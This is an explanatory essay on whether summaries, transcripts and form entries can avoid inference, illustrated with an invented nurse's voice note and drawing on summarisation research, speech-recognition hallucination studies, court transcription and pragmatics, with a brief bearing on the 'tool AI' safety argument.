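# Can a summary avoid inference, and what the answer means for tool AI

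## What inference, summary and tool mean here

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a shorter version of a text. Researchers have built such programs since at least the 1960s. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, now do this routinely. They also transcribe speech and use text to fill in forms. Some people in the AI safety debate regard this kind of work as inherently harmless. They argue that a system that only transcribes, condenses and formats what people have said does not reason, and therefore cannot form plans of its own. This argument depends partly on whether anyone can shorten a text without interpreting it, which is an older question in the philosophy of language.

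A small invented case shows the difficulty. A community nurse finishes a round and dictates a voice note:

> "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets again. Her daughter rang. She said she can't manage the stairs. I've asked for a visit on Tuesday."

A program turns the note into one line for the patient's record:

> "Patient non-compliant; poor mobility; visit arranged"

This looks like plain shortening. But a colleague who reads only the record gets answers to several questions that the nurse left open:

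- To many readers "non-compliant" suggests that Mrs Okafor refused. The nurse reported only that she didn't take the tablets, which fits forgetting, nausea or an empty packet just as well.
- "Poor mobility" is now a fact about the patient. The person who can't manage the stairs could be the daughter, in which case the stairs may explain why nobody was there to help with the tablets.
- Whoever has the trouble with stairs, the nurse was passing on what somebody said. In the record it reads like a clinical finding.
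- The nurse had asked for a visit, and perhaps nobody had answered yet. "Visit arranged" closes the matter, and Tuesday has gone missing.

### Three things called inference

Did the program infer anything? People use the word for at least three different things, and it is easy to talk past one another.

One kind of inference is deliberate reasoning. A doctor who reads the note might think that because this drug causes nausea and Mrs Okafor complained of nausea last month, she may have stopped taking it on purpose. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) use "reasoning" only for cases like this, in which a person is conscious of the premises and sees them as grounds for the conclusion.

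Most inference is automatic. Mercier and Sperber explain that in psychology the word covers the production of any new mental representation from earlier ones, and that the process "need not be deliberate or conscious". They find it in perception and in the control of movement. They also count understanding speech among the automatic kinds, because a listener is aware of what the speaker meant but not of how that understanding came about. A colleague who hears "Her daughter rang" takes "her" to mean Mrs Okafor's without noticing any decision. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning itself depends on automatic inference, because at each step of an argument the conclusion has to seem to follow, and only intuition can make it seem so. Their account is about minds, and whether it also applies to software is a separate question.

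Engineers also use "inference" in a different sense. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it, for a large language model, as running the trained model to get a response to a prompt. In this sense every output of such a model comes from inference, even a word-for-word copy of the nurse's note. The term distinguishes running a model from training it, whether or not the output goes beyond the input.

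For the safety question, the useful sense of "inference" lies between the doctor's and the engineer's. Inference is any step, deliberate or automatic, to something the input doesn't state. Reasoning is a narrower case, in which a chain of steps leads from premises to a conclusion.

### Process and content

Someone who asks for a summary "without inference" could be asking for either of two properties, and a text can have one without the other. A text is non-inferential in process if copying or a fixed rule produced it, with no step that depended on what the text means. It is non-inferential in content if everything in it either appears in the source or must be true if the source is true, however the text was produced.

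A summary can contain an inference even if the process that produced it involved none. Suppose a program does nothing but count the words in each sentence and delete any sentence with fewer than five. Run on the nurse's note, it removes "Her daughter rang" and leaves "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets again. She said she can't manage the stairs. I've asked for a visit on Tuesday." Every remaining word is the nurse's own, but a reader will now think Mrs Okafor herself complained about the stairs, when the nurse was most likely passing on what the daughter said.

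A careful human editor might wonder whether the visit is fixed, reflect that asking for a thing is not the same as getting it, and write "visit requested". The editor reasoned in the full sense to choose those two words, but they add nothing to the note. "Visit requested, not yet confirmed" would go too far, because the nurse didn't mention whether anyone had replied. A guarantee about how a program works therefore doesn't guarantee what its readers will come to believe.

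### Copied summaries and rewritten ones

The word-counting program makes an extractive summary, which consists only of sentences or phrases copied from the source. An abstractive summary, like the line in Mrs Okafor's record, is written in new words. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) describes summarising in general as three successive stages: interpreting the source to get a representation of it, transforming that into a representation of the summary, and generating text from the result. On one view, extraction leaves out the interpreting, and the program treats the source as its own representation, "without any interpretation".

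Copying sentences is as close as summarising comes to the hoped-for machine that only handles text, and Sparck Jones was unimpressed by the results. The copied sentences fit together badly, and the reader, rather than the program, has to infer what the important content might have been.

Extractive summaries give readers plenty of chances to misread them. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 news articles. The checkers found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. The most common, in 15.4%, was a pronoun or similar expression with no clear referent. If the source says that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple, a reader who sees only the extract "He eats an apple" has to guess who "he" is. At most 5% of the summaries contained a pronoun or linking word that pointed to the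 wrong thing, the sort of error that makes a summary plainly false to its source. The other faulty summaries left gaps or gave a slanted impression.

The system with the fewest problems used the crudest rule. It copied the first three sentences of the article, which kept neighbouring sentences together. This suits news stories, whose writers put the important part first, but it would leave the visit out of a summary of the nurse's note.

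### Entailment and faithfulness

A source entails a claim when the claim must be true if the source is true. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, compares this strict definition from linguistics with the looser one that researchers in language technology use to test their systems. Annotators for one well-known test set had instructions to accept a conclusion that was very probable even if it was not certain. In that set, the premise that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries is labelled as entailing that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. Under the strict definition it doesn't, since the team might have interviewed some people twice. The looser definition still excludes some true conclusions. In a later set from the same series, the premise that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany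 does not count as entailing that he is a Wimbledon champion, although he is.

Most people would conclude from the nurse's note that somebody has trouble with stairs, and the looser test allows that conclusion. The strict test allows only the conclusion that somebody said so.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports, and researchers differ on what counts as support. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow paraphrase, omission, broader terms and even "reasonable implications", provided the source supports them. Ding, Luo and colleagues make finer distinctions in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025). They write D for the source document, E for knowledge of the outside world, s for a sentence of the summary and ⊨ for "entails". The right-hand column applies their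 tests to the nurse's note.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | "The nurse has asked for a visit" |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but without such a match | "Mrs Okafor has at least one child" |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do | "The patient has a Nigerian surname" |
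| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not entail it | "A visit is arranged" |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ not-s | "Mrs Okafor took all her tablets" |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different classes | "Somebody said that Mrs Okafor can't manage the stairs" |

Of 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries, Ding and colleagues classed 74% as supported, 15% as fabricated or contradicting, and 9% as out-dependent, the middle ground between the two.

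The contents of E matter more here than the percentages. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of the language itself from E and treat it as part of the document. This includes pragmatics (the knowledge a listener uses to work out what a speaker means in context). An annotator who follows the scheme therefore has to interpret the document before comparing the summary with it. This usually goes unnoticed, but it shows in a news report from their collection, in which Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". One summary had "Syrian airspace" instead, and they classed the sentence as ambiguous because the verdict depends on what "its" refers to. A summary can therefore get a perfect score for faithfulness even though its writer and its judge both had to interpret the source.

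### How a language model writes a summary

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and engineers do not build Sparck Jones's stages into it. They give it a single text, made up of an instruction such as "summarise this note" followed by the note. From the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. If x is the instruction with the note and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁). If the summary so far is "Patient non-compliant; poor mobility; visit", the model might give "arranged" a probability of 50%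 and "requested" 30% (the figures are made up), and no separate step checks whether anyone confirmed the visit. The model also copies by this process, reproducing the note exactly when the nurse's next word is chosen each time. Many current models write out some working in the same way before they start on the answer, which looks much more like the doctor's reasoning than like a listener's automatic grasp of "her".

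### Tools, agents and two claims about safety

Tool AI is AI that gives people information for their decisions but does not act itself. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In 2012, he contrasted tools with agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal.

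Nobody has settled the exact boundary between a tool and an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) lists four marks of an agent rather than defining one: it can reach a goal without precise instructions on how, it affects the world with little or no human mediation, it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and it plans over the long term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines agents as systems that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human oversight. Much of what makes a system an agent lies outside the model, in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding, which includes tools such as memory and a web browser and the code that connects them to the model. The model that wrote "visit arranged" is a tool as long as the line goes to a colleague who reads it. If the same model is connected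 to the clinic's booking system and told to get Mrs Okafor seen by Tuesday, it becomes part of an agent, though the model itself hasn't changed.

People who think tools are safe give two different reasons, which are easy to run together.

One claim is that tools are safe because they do not reason. On this view, a system that only transcribes, condenses and formats never reaches its own conclusions, so it has nothing to base a plan or a deception on.

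The other claim is that tools are safe because they have no goals. Such a system may infer as much as its users like, but nothing in it favours one outcome in the world over another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "disinterested" predictor of this kind.

Evidence that summarising always requires inference would weaken the claim about reasoning but not the claim about goals. How much it would weaken that claim depends on the kind of inference. A summariser can write "visit arranged" as an automatic guess, without deliberating, and a colleague who trusts the summary will still not ring to check.

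## Turning speech into text and text into fields

The nurse's note began as a recording, which one program had to turn into words before another could shorten it. Transcription requires inference, even though it looks like the most mechanical step because a transcript should contain only what the speaker said. A recording holds only changes in air pressure, which differ from one speaker to the next and have no reliable gaps between words, so a speech recogniser has to work out which words most probably produced them.

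### Weighing the sound against expectation

The classic method is an exercise in probability. Call the audio A and a candidate string of words W. The recogniser looks for the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability that the speaker said those words given that sound. Bayes' rule splits this into parts that engineers can estimate:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate W, so the recogniser can ignore it and pick the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W). P(A | W) measures how well the sound fits the words. P(W), the prior, measures how likely anyone is to say those words, before the program takes the recording into account. A prior can come from something as simple as a table of which words follow which in a large collection of text.

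Suppose the noise of a passing lorry covers part of "can't" in "she can't manage the stairs", so that the sound fits "can" somewhat better, by 0.6 to 0.4. But people who ring a nurse about stairs more often say "can't" than "can", so assume a prior of 0.8 to 0.2 in favour of "can't".

| Word | Fit with the sound | Prior | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
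| can't | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The recogniser writes "can't", with a probability of about 0.73, because its prior outweighs the acoustic evidence for "can". With this prior, it would write "can" only if the sound were more than four times as likely under "can" as under "can't".

The nurse did say "can't", so the prior produced the right word here. If the daughter had rung to say that her mother can manage the stairs now, the same unclear sound would still have produced "can't", and the record would contain the opposite of what the daughter reported. A prior helps on average because people mostly say the usual things. Its errors occur when someone says something unusual, which may be what a colleague most needs to know.

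If engineers left out the prior by treating all words as equally likely, the recogniser would follow the sound and write "can". But it would then have to choose at random between "stairs" and "stares", which sound the same. Any recogniser therefore has to go beyond the sound, and that step counts as inference because the audio does not settle which word is right. This is far from reasoning, because the program multiplies two numbers and, if the prior comes from word counts, nothing in the calculation depends on what stairs are. It may be right to say that transcription software doesn't reason, but the transcript can still contain a word that the nurse never said.

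### Text that nobody spoke

Most advanced recognisers no longer keep the two factors separate. They use a single "end-to-end" model, which learns from recordings paired with transcripts and estimates P(W | A) directly, often one token at a time, as P(w₁ | A) × P(w₂ | A, w₁) × …, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the transcript's tokens. This is the summariser's formula with the audio in place of the instruction and the note. Each token depends on the audio and on the transcript so far. The prior still affects the result, but the model doesn't calculate it separately. In the older design, engineers could raise P(W) to a power to give expectation more or less weight, but an end-to-end model has no built-in way to do this.

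When the sound is weak, a speech recogniser can base its next words almost entirely on the transcript so far. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in Whisper, a recogniser OpenAI released in 2022. They took 13,140 recordings, each about ten seconds long, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers ran every recording through it twice in the spring of 2023. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed and ran longer than the true text. In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke.

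One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper transcribed this roughly right and then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May, it added a line about dipping sticks in egg wash. Nothing in the audio supports either addition, but both are reasonable guesses at how a recipe continues. Whisper also added a passage about a knife and several killings to a speaker's story about a boy and an umbrella. The researchers classified 38% of the transcripts with invented text as containing something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or relative, or a false air of authority. In an example of false authority, Whisper ended a speaker's account of Cinderella with thanks for watching.

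Whisper added text to 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses probably explain part of the gap, because the audio does little to constrain the transcript during a pause. Speech was absent for 41% of the running time in the aphasia group and 15% in the comparison group.

The method misses any invented text that was the same both times, so the true rate in 2023 was probably higher. In December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison is skewed in favor of the other services, because the researchers had chosen those recordings for Whisper's failures.

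Later work has mostly used a harsher test, on recordings that contain no speech, so any word in the transcript is invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues tried sounds of different types and lengths. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of the inputs. Common outputs included fillers, subtitle phrases and repeated acknowledgements. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same model on another set of clips, so the rate depends heavily on which noises a tester picks.

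Newer recognisers from other developers also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of recognising whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. Some recognisers may have learned this behaviour from another recogniser's output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts. However, Distil-Whisper apparently invents less than Whisper does on long recordings.

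Engineers can lower these rates considerably. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran and cut the rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) used further training to remove over 80% of the inventions on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy. *Whisper-Aware LLM* introduces a recogniser that learns to represent how uncertain the signal is, with a rate of 4.5%. None of these figures predicts how often a clinic's transcripts will contain invented text, because nurses' recordings are mostly speech. They come closer to measuring the effect of expectation alone, when there is almost no speech to correct it.

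### Human transcribers and unfamiliar English

People also have priors, which come from the speech they grew up with and trained on. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. According to Jones and Kalbfeld's online account of the study, 27 reporters took part, a third of the city's official pool. They heard 83 sentences of everyday speech recorded by nine native speakers of the dialect. Each sentence played twice, loudly, with ten seconds of silence afterwards, and the reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court. They wrote down what they heard and then paraphrased it in "classroom English".

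All of them were certified at 95% accuracy. On this test they got 82.9% of words and 59.5% of whole sentences right, and their errors changed the who, what, when or where in 31% of the sentences. One changed "He don't be in that neighborhood" to "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes both who the sentence is about and their relation to the place.

Another error shows how expectations affect transcription. In the sentence "That cop partner been got transferred", a stressed "been" means the transfer happened a good while ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that one court reporter wrote, "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." A listener who doesn't know the construction gives it a prior close to zero and has to find other words that fit the sound, such as the name Ben. Sometimes no familiar words fit. One reporter transcribed "He don't eat meat" as "He's bindling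 me" and repeated those words as the paraphrase.

Jones and Kalbfeld think the reporters misheard largely because they didn't understand. In one place they give the share of correct paraphrases as 33%, and in another they give the share of wrong ones as 77%. These figures don't agree, but both put accuracy far below that for transcription. Accuracy in transcribing was only weakly linked to accuracy in paraphrasing. Some reporters got every word of a sentence right and then paraphrased it wrongly, and a few did the reverse. So a person can sometimes transcribe a sentence exactly without understanding it, which gives some support to people who hope to separate the two jobs. The experiment was also harder than a courtroom in one way, because the reporters heard each sentence without any conversation around it.

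The certificates also have a weakness. A transcriber who wrote "can" for "can't" in the nurse's 24-word note and got everything else right would score 95.8% and pass.

### Choices that every transcript involves

A transcriber who hears every word still has to make decisions. The linguist Elinor Ochs made the classic case for this in "Transcription as Theory" (1979), which grew out of research on how children learn to talk. She called transcription "a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions", and a review by Davidson (2009), in *Transcription*, found that the claim still held thirty years later. One of her examples is layout. When a transcript runs down the page like a play, readers tend to take each line as a reply to the line above. Small children often aren't replying to anyone, so that layout can make a child look incoherent when the child is just busy with something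 else. Ochs thought "a more useful transcript is a more selective one", because writing everything down would hide what the researcher is looking for.

Bucholtz (2000), in *The politics of transcription*, separates decisions about what to transcribe from decisions about how to write it, and shows how both can affect a criminal case. In 1995 a public defender in California asked her to compare a videotaped police interrogation with a transcript made for the police by a transcription service. The suspect had confessed to burglary after asking to kiss his fiancée, who was also in custody. In the police transcript the officer says, "I'm not going to make you deal with anybody", which sounds protective. Bucholtz heard "I'm not going to make a deal with anybody", which sounds like bargaining.

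The omissions in the police transcript mattered as much as its words. When the suspect asked for the kiss, the officer agreed, and the next part is marked "unintelligible". Bucholtz heard the suspect ask there for a promise and the officer answer, "Not before we talk." Without that answer, the officer appears to promise the kiss unconditionally. The spelling also varied slightly by speaker: the police transcriber wrote "you got to understand" in a line credited to the suspect and "you've got to understand" in lines credited to the officer. Bucholtz credited all of these lines to the officer. The court accepted that the confession was voluntary, and the man went to prison for life under California's three-strikes law.

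Bucholtz acknowledges weaknesses in her own transcript. She worked for the defence from a poor third-generation copy, and only the suspect's lawyer checked what she heard. She concludes that neither transcript is objective.

Hammersley (2010), in *Reproducing or constructing?*, argues against writers who treat transcripts as a kind of fiction. He lists nine groups of decisions that transcribers make, including whether to time pauses and whether to use a label such as "Teacher", which may suggest that everything the person says is said as a teacher. He also grants that transcribers hear words and meanings together, and recognise words more easily when they make a sensible statement. But he insists that transcribers are trying to capture something that existed before the transcript. That seems right for the interrogation, where the officer said either "make a deal" or "make you deal", and a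 cleaner recording might settle which. Whether a transcript should mark pauses or gestures depends on what the reader needs it for, so no recording could settle that.

### Punctuation, numbers and dates

Speakers don't pronounce commas, so whoever writes the transcript has to supply them, and sometimes a lot depends on one. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a US federal appeals court had to decide whether a dairy in Maine owed its delivery drivers overtime pay. State law exempted certain kinds of work with perishable food from overtime, in a list that ended "packing for shipment or distribution". With a comma after "shipment", distribution would be a separate item on the list, and the drivers, who distributed milk, would not be owed overtime. Without the comma, the last item could be packing alone, whether for shipment or for distribution, so the drivers, who didn't pack, could be owed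 overtime.

The dairy argued that a list needs an "or" before its last item, and that the drivers' reading left the list without one. The drivers pointed out that all the other kinds of work on the list ended in "-ing". The court found the wording ambiguous and ruled for the drivers, because Maine reads its wage laws in the worker's favour. If a legislator had dictated that list to a program that tidies up punctuation, a comma added by the program could have decided the case.

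A full stop can do the same to the nurse's note:

- "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets again. Her daughter rang."
- "Mrs Okafor didn't take her tablets. Again her daughter rang."

Both versions have the same words in the same order, but one describes a patient who keeps missing her medicine and the other a daughter who keeps phoning. The nurse's pauses and tone would usually show which she meant, but a program that punctuates a finished transcript doesn't have access to them.

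Converting spoken numbers into figures raises the same problem. If the nurse says "two fifty milligram tablets", she may mean two 50 mg tablets or an unstated number of 250 mg tablets, and a program that writes digits has to choose. Dates depend on facts outside the note. If she says "Tuesday" in a note dictated on Monday, 7 December 2026, she could mean the next day or the Tuesday of the following week. A program that enters 08/12/2026 has guessed that she meant the next day, and an American colleague will read the date as 12 August.

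### Filling in a form

Much of what people call formatting is filling in fields. The short form below, invented as an example, shows the entry a program might choose after reading the nurse's note.

| Field | Permitted values | Entry | Does the note entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets taken | Yes, No | No | Yes |
| Reason not taken | Refused, Forgot | Refused | No, the nurse gave no reason |
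| Mobility | Good, Poor | Poor | No, "she" may be the daughter |
| Visit | Arranged, Not needed | Arranged | No, the nurse had only asked |

In the field for the reason, every permitted value is stronger than the source, because "refused" and "forgot" each entail "didn't take", but "didn't take" entails neither. If the form won't accept a blank, no program can fill that field faithfully, however well it understands the note, and neither can a careful human clerk. A program could avoid inference in its process by choosing a value at random, but the record would still contain a reason that nobody gave. By requiring a reason, the person who designed the form made the inference inevitable.

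Fields also leave out uncertainty. In the smudged recording, "can't" had a probability of 0.73. If the program is also evenly split on whether "she" is Mrs Okafor or her daughter, the chance that anyone reported trouble with stairs for Mrs Okafor is 0.73 × 0.5, or about 36%. The form can record "Poor" but not that probability.

A more flexible kind of record has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Mrs Okafor, did not take, tablets). In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models turn 30 English sentences into such records, including what the sentences only implied, and asked people to judge the results. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had answers from 205 university students and 75 paid online workers, who judged different sets of sentences.

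Reported speech needs a record inside a record. "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her" becomes (Jordan, heard, (Bob, was looking for, Jordan)). The inner record may be false, since Jordan may have misheard. In the nurse's note, "she can't manage the stairs" is also an inner record, and "poor mobility" got into Mrs Okafor's file because a program stored it without the outer record.

Models were bad at telling the difference. In early trials, De Santis and colleagues asked various models whether a given record was asserted, that is, presented in the sentence as true. The models were right about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The team dropped the question and decided never to treat an inner record as valid by itself. Their paper reports this result in one sentence and doesn't name the models. The two in the main experiment, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini,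 date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

People accepted most of the finished records, marking between 3% and 14% for removal, depending on the model and the set of sentences. But they also wanted many more records. For the sentences about social situations, Mistral's model produced a median of 9 records per sentence and people proposed 13 additions, while GPT-4o mini produced a median of 6 and people proposed 16. Around 34 students answered each questionnaire, so the additions probably combine many readers' ideas, and any one reader may have wanted fewer.

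The models were often more cautious than people. In the social sentences, they rejected inferences that people found reasonable. When asked which of two events came first, they answered that there was no clear relation in a third of cases, compared with 7% for people. People also tended to label a record "factual" when it restated the sentence in new words, while the models had labelled it a deduction. This is a problem for anyone who plans to check records by asking readers whether the program added something, because readers make many small inferences themselves and may not notice that the program has made the same ones.

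### The price of interpreting less

A clinic that wants as little interpretation as possible could keep the recording and never transcribe it. Ashmore and Reed observe in *Innocence and Nostalgia in Conversation Analysis* that even conversation analysts, some of whom write very detailed transcripts, treat the tape as a real object and the transcript as a construction. But nobody can skim a recording or search it for a patient's name, and a colleague with thirty patients to see won't play thirty recordings. Colleagues who do listen will interpret the sound using their own prior expectations, as the court reporters did, and two of them may hear different words.

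A ranked list of transcripts shows some of the doubt. The colleague would see "can't" at 0.73 and "can" at 0.27, and might ring to check. However, the ranking still comes from the prior, and ten doubtful words with two candidates each give 1,024 possible transcripts. In practice, a program would have to produce a single text and decide which words are doubtful enough to mark. An easy check for invented sentences, used by Koenecke and colleagues, is to run the recogniser twice and distrust whatever changes. This doubles the computing and misses any invention that comes out the same both times. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of stock inventions for software to delete, but if "thank you" is on such a list, the software may also delete a patient's real thanks.

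Leaving out punctuation and keeping every "um" avoids the problem of the full stop after "tablets", but gives a text that few people can read comfortably. Bucholtz adds that faithful spelling has social drawbacks. She transcribed an African American speaker's contributions to a radio discussion using technical notation that marked his pronunciation, and worried that this made his English look exotic. The newspaper that sponsored the discussion had instead standardised much of his grammar, kept his "ain't", and cut 67 lines from the middle of his argument, so that he came across as less logical than he was.

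A free-text field on the form can record "didn't take her tablets again" exactly as the nurse said it. But the clinic then can't count how many patients refused their medicine last month until somebody reads and sorts all the entries. That person still has to infer the reasons, later and without having met the patients.

An "unclear" option lets the form's answers be counted without adding a false reason. But it lumps together cases where the nurse didn't know the reason, where she knew but didn't mention it, and where the program couldn't make out the word. Busy staff may also start using it for everything. And it is not always neutral, since the police transcriber wrote "unintelligible" where Bucholtz heard the officer set his condition.

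The nurse could clear up most of this in a few seconds if the program asked her who can't manage the stairs and whether she knows why the tablets are still in the packet. Her answers would add information without any inference, but the program would have to interrupt her and be able to tell which questions are worth asking. Jones and Kalbfeld want court reporters to ask, too, when they are unsure what a witness said. They write that the courts officially encourage this but strongly discourage it in practice.

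## Whether understanding a sentence already takes inference

Suppose the nurse has confirmed that every word in the transcript is hers. A reader, whether a colleague or a program, still has to get from the words to what she meant. Philosophers of language disagree about whether that step is an inference. Most of them start from Paul Grice, whose 1967 Harvard lectures shaped the modern study of how context affects what people communicate.

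### What people say and what they imply

Grice separated what a speaker says from what she conveys without saying it. Carston repeats one of his examples in *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*. A driver says, "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has said only that there is a garage nearby. The driver also infers that it is probably open, because otherwise there would be no point in mentioning it.

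Grice explained this by the expectation that people cooperate when they talk. Sperber and Wilson (2005), in *Pragmatics*, list the standards he thought hearers expect speakers to meet: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer looks for something further the speaker could have meant, which Grice called an implicature.

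When the nurse says "I've asked for a visit on Tuesday," a colleague can infer that nobody has confirmed it, because she would normally have said so if she had known the visit was fixed. This is an implicature and not part of what she said, since she could add "and they've just confirmed it" without contradicting herself. An editor who writes "visit requested, not yet confirmed" has recorded the implicature as if she had stated it.

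In *Exploding Explicatures*, Borg describes Grice's notion of what is said as consisting of the meanings of the words and the way the sentence combines them, with limited help from context. Sperber and Wilson illustrate that help with "I have two pupils now". The hearer has to settle whether the pupils are students or parts of an eye, who is speaking, and when.

If Grice was right, a cautious summariser could report what is said and leave out every implicature, but it would still have to work out who "she" is in "She said she can't manage the stairs". According to Sperber and Wilson, Grice seems not to have pursued the idea that inference contributes to explicit content, except perhaps in choosing between senses and finding referents. Those are also the hardest parts of reading the nurse's note.

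Borg also reports psychological evidence that hearers sometimes take "some" to mean "some but not all" before the speaker has finished the sentence. In those cases, they can't have worked out all of what is said before starting on the implicatures.

### Comprehension as inference throughout

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory, go much further than Grice. In their view, an utterance is evidence of what the speaker means, and the hearer has to infer the explicit part of the meaning as well as the implied part. The sentence "It is raining" doesn't mention a place, but someone who says it while looking out of a window in London usually means that it is raining in London. Carston's examples include "On the top shelf", said at breakfast to somebody searching a low cupboard. The speaker has told him where the marmalade is without mentioning marmalade.

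Readers have to complete the nurse's note in the same way. "Didn't take her tablets" means Mrs Okafor didn't swallow the doses that were due, although the same words could describe a woman who left her tablets at home when she went on holiday.

Sperber and Wilson explain how hearers manage this with a definition and a procedure. Information is relevant to a person to the extent that it combines with what they already know to give them worthwhile conclusions, and it is less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Anyone who speaks to somebody is asking for attention, and so invites the hearer to presume that the utterance is worth the effort. The hearer can then proceed in two steps:

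1. Try interpretations in the order in which they come to mind, starting with the one that takes the least effort.
2. Stop at the first interpretation that is as relevant as expected.

Carston gives an example in which Ann asks, "Shall we play tennis?" and Bob replies, "It's raining." Ann has asked a yes-or-no question, so she expects an answer that points to yes or no. She easily recalls that people don't play tennis where it is raining. Bob doesn't say where it is raining, so she fills in the first place that connects with this thought, which is where she and Bob are. From these two premises she concludes that they can't play, and she knows why. This meets her expectation, so she doesn't look for another interpretation.

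Carston warns against reading this as a sequence of steps, although it resembles a small proof. Ann may guess at once that the answer is no, then work backwards to the place that would justify it. She isn't aware of doing any of this. In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson attribute such inference to a dedicated comprehension module, a part of the mind with its own special principles. The inference they describe is automatic rather than deliberate.

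The two steps also show how "poor mobility" could get into Mrs Okafor's record. A colleague who opens her file expects to learn about her, so she is the first person to come to mind as the one who can't manage the stairs. The daughter has just rung, so she is the obvious person to have said so. This reading also explains why the nurse asked for a visit. Because the procedure ends at a reading that is good enough, the colleague stops there and never considers that it might be the daughter who can't manage the stairs.

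### Association as direct as perception

The French philosopher François Recanati agrees that context contributes a great deal to what is said, but denies that hearers infer what is said. In *Does Linguistic Communication Rest on Inference?* (2002), he argues that communication is as direct as perception. On this view, hearers don't work out what a sentence means from evidence about the speaker, just as people who see a cup on a table don't work out that it is there from evidence about light.

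Recanati (2003), in *Primary pragmatic processes*, a chapter of *Literal Meaning*, divides the hearer's work into two kinds of process. Primary processes determine explicit content, such as the place meant by "It is raining" or the person meant by "she". They must happen before there is a complete statement to reason from, and the hearer is aware only of the result. Secondary processes start from the fact that the speaker has said something and derive an implicature from it, and the hearer could explain the connection if asked. In the next chapter, *Relevance-theoretic objections*, Recanati allows genuine inference about explicit content only when the normal process gives "weird results" and the hearer has to think about what the speaker believes and intends.

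Mazzone (2011), in *Schemata and Associative Processes in Pragmatics*, uses Recanati's example to explain how association alone could find the right person for a pronoun: "John was arrested by a policeman yesterday; he had just stolen a wallet." When the hearer reaches "he", both men are candidates, and the policeman may even be more active in the hearer's mind. But "arrested" and "stolen" both call up a schema, a stored pattern of how things usually go, in which the person who steals is the person who gets arrested. The schema makes John more active, and the hearer picks the most active candidate without needing a premise about the speaker.

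In the nurse's note, the patient, the stairs and the visit fit a familiar pattern of a frail person living at home, so a reader would probably again take "she" to mean Mrs Okafor. Recanati's account and relevance theory therefore lead to the same reading, with the same chance of being wrong, but differ over what kind of process produced it.

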